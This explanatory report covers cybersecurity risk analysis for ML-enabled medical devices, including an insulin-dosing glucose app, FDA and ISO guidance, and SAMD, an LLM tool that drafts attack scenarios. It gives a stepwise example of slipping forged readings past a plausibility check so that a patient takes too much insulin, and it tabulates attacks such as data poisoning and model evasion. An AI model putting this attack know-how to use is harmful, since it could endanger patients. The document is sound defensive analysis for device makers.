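The safety file should already contain this hazardous situation, because sugar on a patient's finger can also make a reading much too high. Software faults can corrupt the data too. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) lists a recall of 126,271 units of the Dario glucose system, whose phone app could record the same reading twice.

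In the first control, the meter signs each reading with a secret key and the cloud checks the signature. This stops a stranger from forging readings and reveals any changes made by malicious software on the phone. FDA similarly advises manufacturers to consider adding their own protection to Bluetooth links, in case someone finds a weakness in Bluetooth itself.

The second control is a plausibility check. The app predicts each reading and asks for another measurement if the reading differs from the prediction by more than 40. This would catch the jump from 120 to 220, and also most cases of sugar on a finger. But an attacker who has extracted the meter's key can get past it in two steps. The attacker first sends 160, and the patient injects 0.8 units, which lowers the true level from 120 to 80. The app now expects a reading of 120, so the attacker can send 160 again. The patient injects another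 0.8 units, which lowers the true level to 40. Both readings pass because the app bases its second prediction on the first false reading.

A third control limits the damage by capping the app's recommendation at one unit in any four hours, unless the patient measures again with a second, unconnected meter and types in the result. With one unit, the true level falls only to 70. The cap also delays treatment for a patient whose level really is 320 and who needs four units, so the patient must have the second meter within reach.

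### A control that creates a new hazard

The signature check can also hurt patients. Suppose the cloud discards every reading without a valid signature, and a fault in renewing the keys leaves 1,000 patients without dose recommendations for one day each year. Some of them skip insulin they need, and if high blood glucose seriously harms 1% of the 1,000, the check harms ten patients a year. Since 20% of attacks would do serious harm, the check in this form has to prevent more than 50 successful attacks a year to prevent more serious harm than it causes.

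A better design keeps showing the reading, marks it as unverified, and tells the patient to use the second meter or a dosing plan written by a doctor. If 95% of patients follow this instruction, the harm from the fault falls to one case every two years, and the check is worthwhile if it prevents more than 2.5 attacks a year. The security team might never have found this problem alone, because from its point of view the system was correctly rejecting unverified data.

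Some risk remains because anyone who can unlock the phone, such as an abusive relative, can type in a false result, and malicious software could change the dose on the screen after the cloud has calculated it. This patient injects by hand, so there is no insulin pump to enforce its own dose limit. The manufacturer should record both attacks with their exploitability and severity, decide whether the benefits outweigh the overall remaining risk, and tell patients what to watch for. After sale, it should monitor failed signatures and disagreements between the two meters.

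Mitra and colleagues describe a similar attack on d-Nav, an FDA-cleared app that recommends insulin doses. In their nine-step scenario, the attacker finds the patient's Wi-Fi network, breaks in through a router with a known, unpatched weakness, and alters glucose readings on their way to the cloud. One step is model inversion, in which the attacker infers details about the patient from the model to choose a suitable false value. That step would make the attack more precise, but an attacker who knows only that higher readings lead to more insulin could skip it, so it should not lower the exploitability rating. A language model wrote the steps, and the researchers assumed the vulnerable router, so the scenario justifies testing d-Nav but does not prove that the attack works.

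### Guidance on poisoning, evasion and data leaks

AAMI first published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to AI in 2022, as TechNation reported, and followed it with TIR34971 in 2023. Its international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, came out in June 2026. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) explains that the new specification adds guidance to each step of ISO 14971 without creating a new process. The specification's table of example hazards has 15 rows, on subjects including data quality, overfitting, bias, data storage and excessive trust in the device.

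These subjects are useful starting points for both kinds of cause. For example, poor data quality can result from a careless clinic or from data poisoning. But a team still needs to get a list of attacks from another source. NSF also observes that the document identifies risks but rarely explains how to measure them, so it won't provide a threshold for the plausibility check.

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific about attacks. FDA also asks for penetration testing and for fuzz testing, in which testers feed the software malformed inputs.

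| Attack | In the glucose system | Controls that the draft suggests | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters old readings or doses, so the next version recommends too much insulin | Validate and authenticate data, look for anomalies, check hashes, use adversarial training | Someone falsified the data before the manufacturer computed the hash |
| Model evasion | Someone sends readings designed to produce a wrong dose | Adversarial training and strict checks on inputs | The false readings look ordinary |
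| Data leakage | Someone obtains patients' glucose histories | Access controls, encryption, removal of identities | A stolen history helps an attacker choose plausible readings |

Adversarial training would not help against the falsified reading of 220, because the model's dose of two units is correct for a patient whose level really is 220. Training the model to discount such readings would leave genuine patients with too little insulin. Protection has to come from checking the reading's source or taking a second measurement. Adversarial training makes more sense for a device that interprets images, and FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they manage any resulting loss of accuracy.

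AAMI covers these threats, from data collection to maintenance, in a separate report, CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that since the draft guidance and CR515 appeared, FDA has asked far more questions about data poisoning and data access, even for products with only a USB port and no internet connection. Manufacturers should therefore prepare answers now, although the draft guidance isn't final.

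| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Current edition published in 2019 |
| AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96 | Published; FDA's 2026 guidance refers to both |
| FDA guidance on cybersecurity | Final; the edition of 3 February 2026 replaced that of June 2025 |
| AAMI TIR34971 | Published in 2023; ISO/TS 24971-2 builds on it |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Published in June 2026 |
| AAMI CR515 | Published in 2025; on FDA's list of recognised standards since 19 February 2026 |
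| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft of January 2025, apparently still not final |

FDA reissued the cybersecurity guidance mainly to match its new quality management rules, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. The draft AI guidance still refers to the 2023 edition, which FDA has since replaced twice. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027, but that doesn't guarantee that FDA will finalize this draft.

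ISO (2026) excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI from ISO/TS 24971-2. NSF criticises this boundary as unclear because generative models are also machine learning models, and some devices use them only to classify. If the glucose app added a chatbot to explain its doses, the manufacturer would have to decide which parts of the app the document covers and justify the choice. FDA had apparently authorised no generative AI device by June 2026. In August, FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should regulate such devices.

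### Studies of cleared devices

Mitra and colleagues examined 15 AI devices by hand and judged 11 vulnerable to false data sent through connected equipment. They also read the public summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA. For over 65% of AI devices, the summary either had no information on how the manufacturer assessed security or described a method the researchers considered inadequate. This figure is weak evidence about actual practice because some manufacturers may have done more than they published, and the researchers were presenting their own tools as a better method.

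Reports of real problems are more informative about connected equipment. Mitra and colleagues cite a recall in FDA's most serious class over a possible weakness in the remote controls of insulin pumps used by more than 90,000 people. Another recall covered over 64,000 pumps that an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to control. These recalls show that manufacturers took the weaknesses seriously, but not that anyone used them to hurt a patient.

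Hallajiyan and colleagues then automated much of the analysis in a tool called SAMD, which applies STPA-Sec. SAMD finds the technologies named in a device's documents and looks up their known vulnerabilities. It uses the language model GPT-4o to select the vulnerabilities that could let false data into the device and to write an attack scenario for each. The researchers tried SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices.

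| Device | What it does | Vulnerabilities selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density in CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

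The researchers confirmed 36 of the 57 selected vulnerabilities, a reported precision of 63.2%. For d-Nav, the device closest to the glucose system, more than half of the selections were wrong. The tool is still useful for narrowing a search, since it selected the 57 from 165 vulnerabilities.

Two other language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, evaluated the scenarios, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. The reported accuracy of 95.3% is the average of the five devices' scores, so the single scenario for KIDScore D3 counts as much as the 17 for IDx-DR. Counting each scenario equally gives 32 out of 36, or 89%. SAMD generated scenarios only for vulnerabilities that people had confirmed. Without that check, if every scenario based on a wrong selection counted as an error, its accuracy would have been at most 32 out of 57, or 56%.

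The judges checked whether the steps fitted the device and the vulnerability. Nobody carried out the attacks, so the score doesn't measure how many would work, how hard they would be, or how often they would harm a patient. Language models may also make the same mistakes about security, so two judges may be less independent than they seem.

It is also unclear how much SAMD misses. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities it had rejected and found none that were relevant, but about 12 of the 108 could still be relevant. The tool looks up only the ten newest vulnerabilities for each technology, and it can't find technologies that the public documents leave out. It also rejects weaknesses that can only interrupt a service, so in the glucose system it would miss an attack that blocks readings and leaves patients without a dose.

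The researchers estimate that a person would need 5.5 hours to do the search for IDx-DR, while SAMD took about three minutes. Their own formula gives nearly nine minutes for SAMD, but either time would let a manufacturer repeat the search every week. They recommend that a person review the results. SAMD is probably best used to suggest entries for the security file, with the security team confirming and testing each entry before passing it to the safety team.

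### Manufacturer, meter and hospital

The FDA describes cybersecurity as a responsibility shared by manufacturers, hospitals, healthcare staff and patients. For the glucose system, the tasks could be divided like this.

| Party | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Maker of the app and model | Choose which meters to support, check signatures, limit doses, explain the remaining risks |
| Maker of the meter | Protect the secret key, fix weaknesses, announce when support will end |
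| Cloud company | Keep the servers running and secure, report breaches |
| Hospital or clinic | Update the phones it issues, protect its network, teach patients what to do without a recommendation |
| Patient | Install updates and keep a second meter |

The meter is the weakest point because a patient may buy it separately from a company that has no contract with the app's maker, which can set requirements only for its own suppliers. Hallajiyan and colleagues point out that patients or healthcare staff often connect such equipment after sale, without expertise in security. They also warn that the maker of the AI software may still be liable for harm from manipulated inputs, because its product makes the clinical decision. The app's maker therefore has an interest in supporting fewer meters and testing each one, although patients would have less choice and might have to replace a meter that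 works.

Relying on a cloud company creates a similar problem. MITRE found that the growing use of outside cloud and AI services changes how device makers have to manage risk, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The app's maker can write security requirements into its contract with the cloud company, but it also needs a plan for outages.

Hospitals control the network and decide when to install many of the updates, so the manufacturer can't secure the whole system alone. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice reporting that about 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. A hospital can reduce its exposure before it buys a device, and Arnett suggests that FDA's recognition of CR515 gives hospitals another document to ask manufacturers about. FDA also recommends a software bill of materials, which lists all the software components in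 a device. Section 524B requires one for internet-capable devices. A hospital can use these lists to find which of its devices contain a component with a newly discovered weakness.

A manufacturer can transfer some of the risk to users, but under FDA's conditions it must know, assess and communicate the relevant risks, including what will happen when support ends, and consider whether the user can take on the task. A hospital's IT department can probably isolate an old phone from the rest of its network, but a patient at home can't be expected to find and repair a weakness in a router. A warning in the manual to "use a secure network" would leave that patient's risk almost unchanged, so the signature check and the dose limit have to work even on an insecure network.
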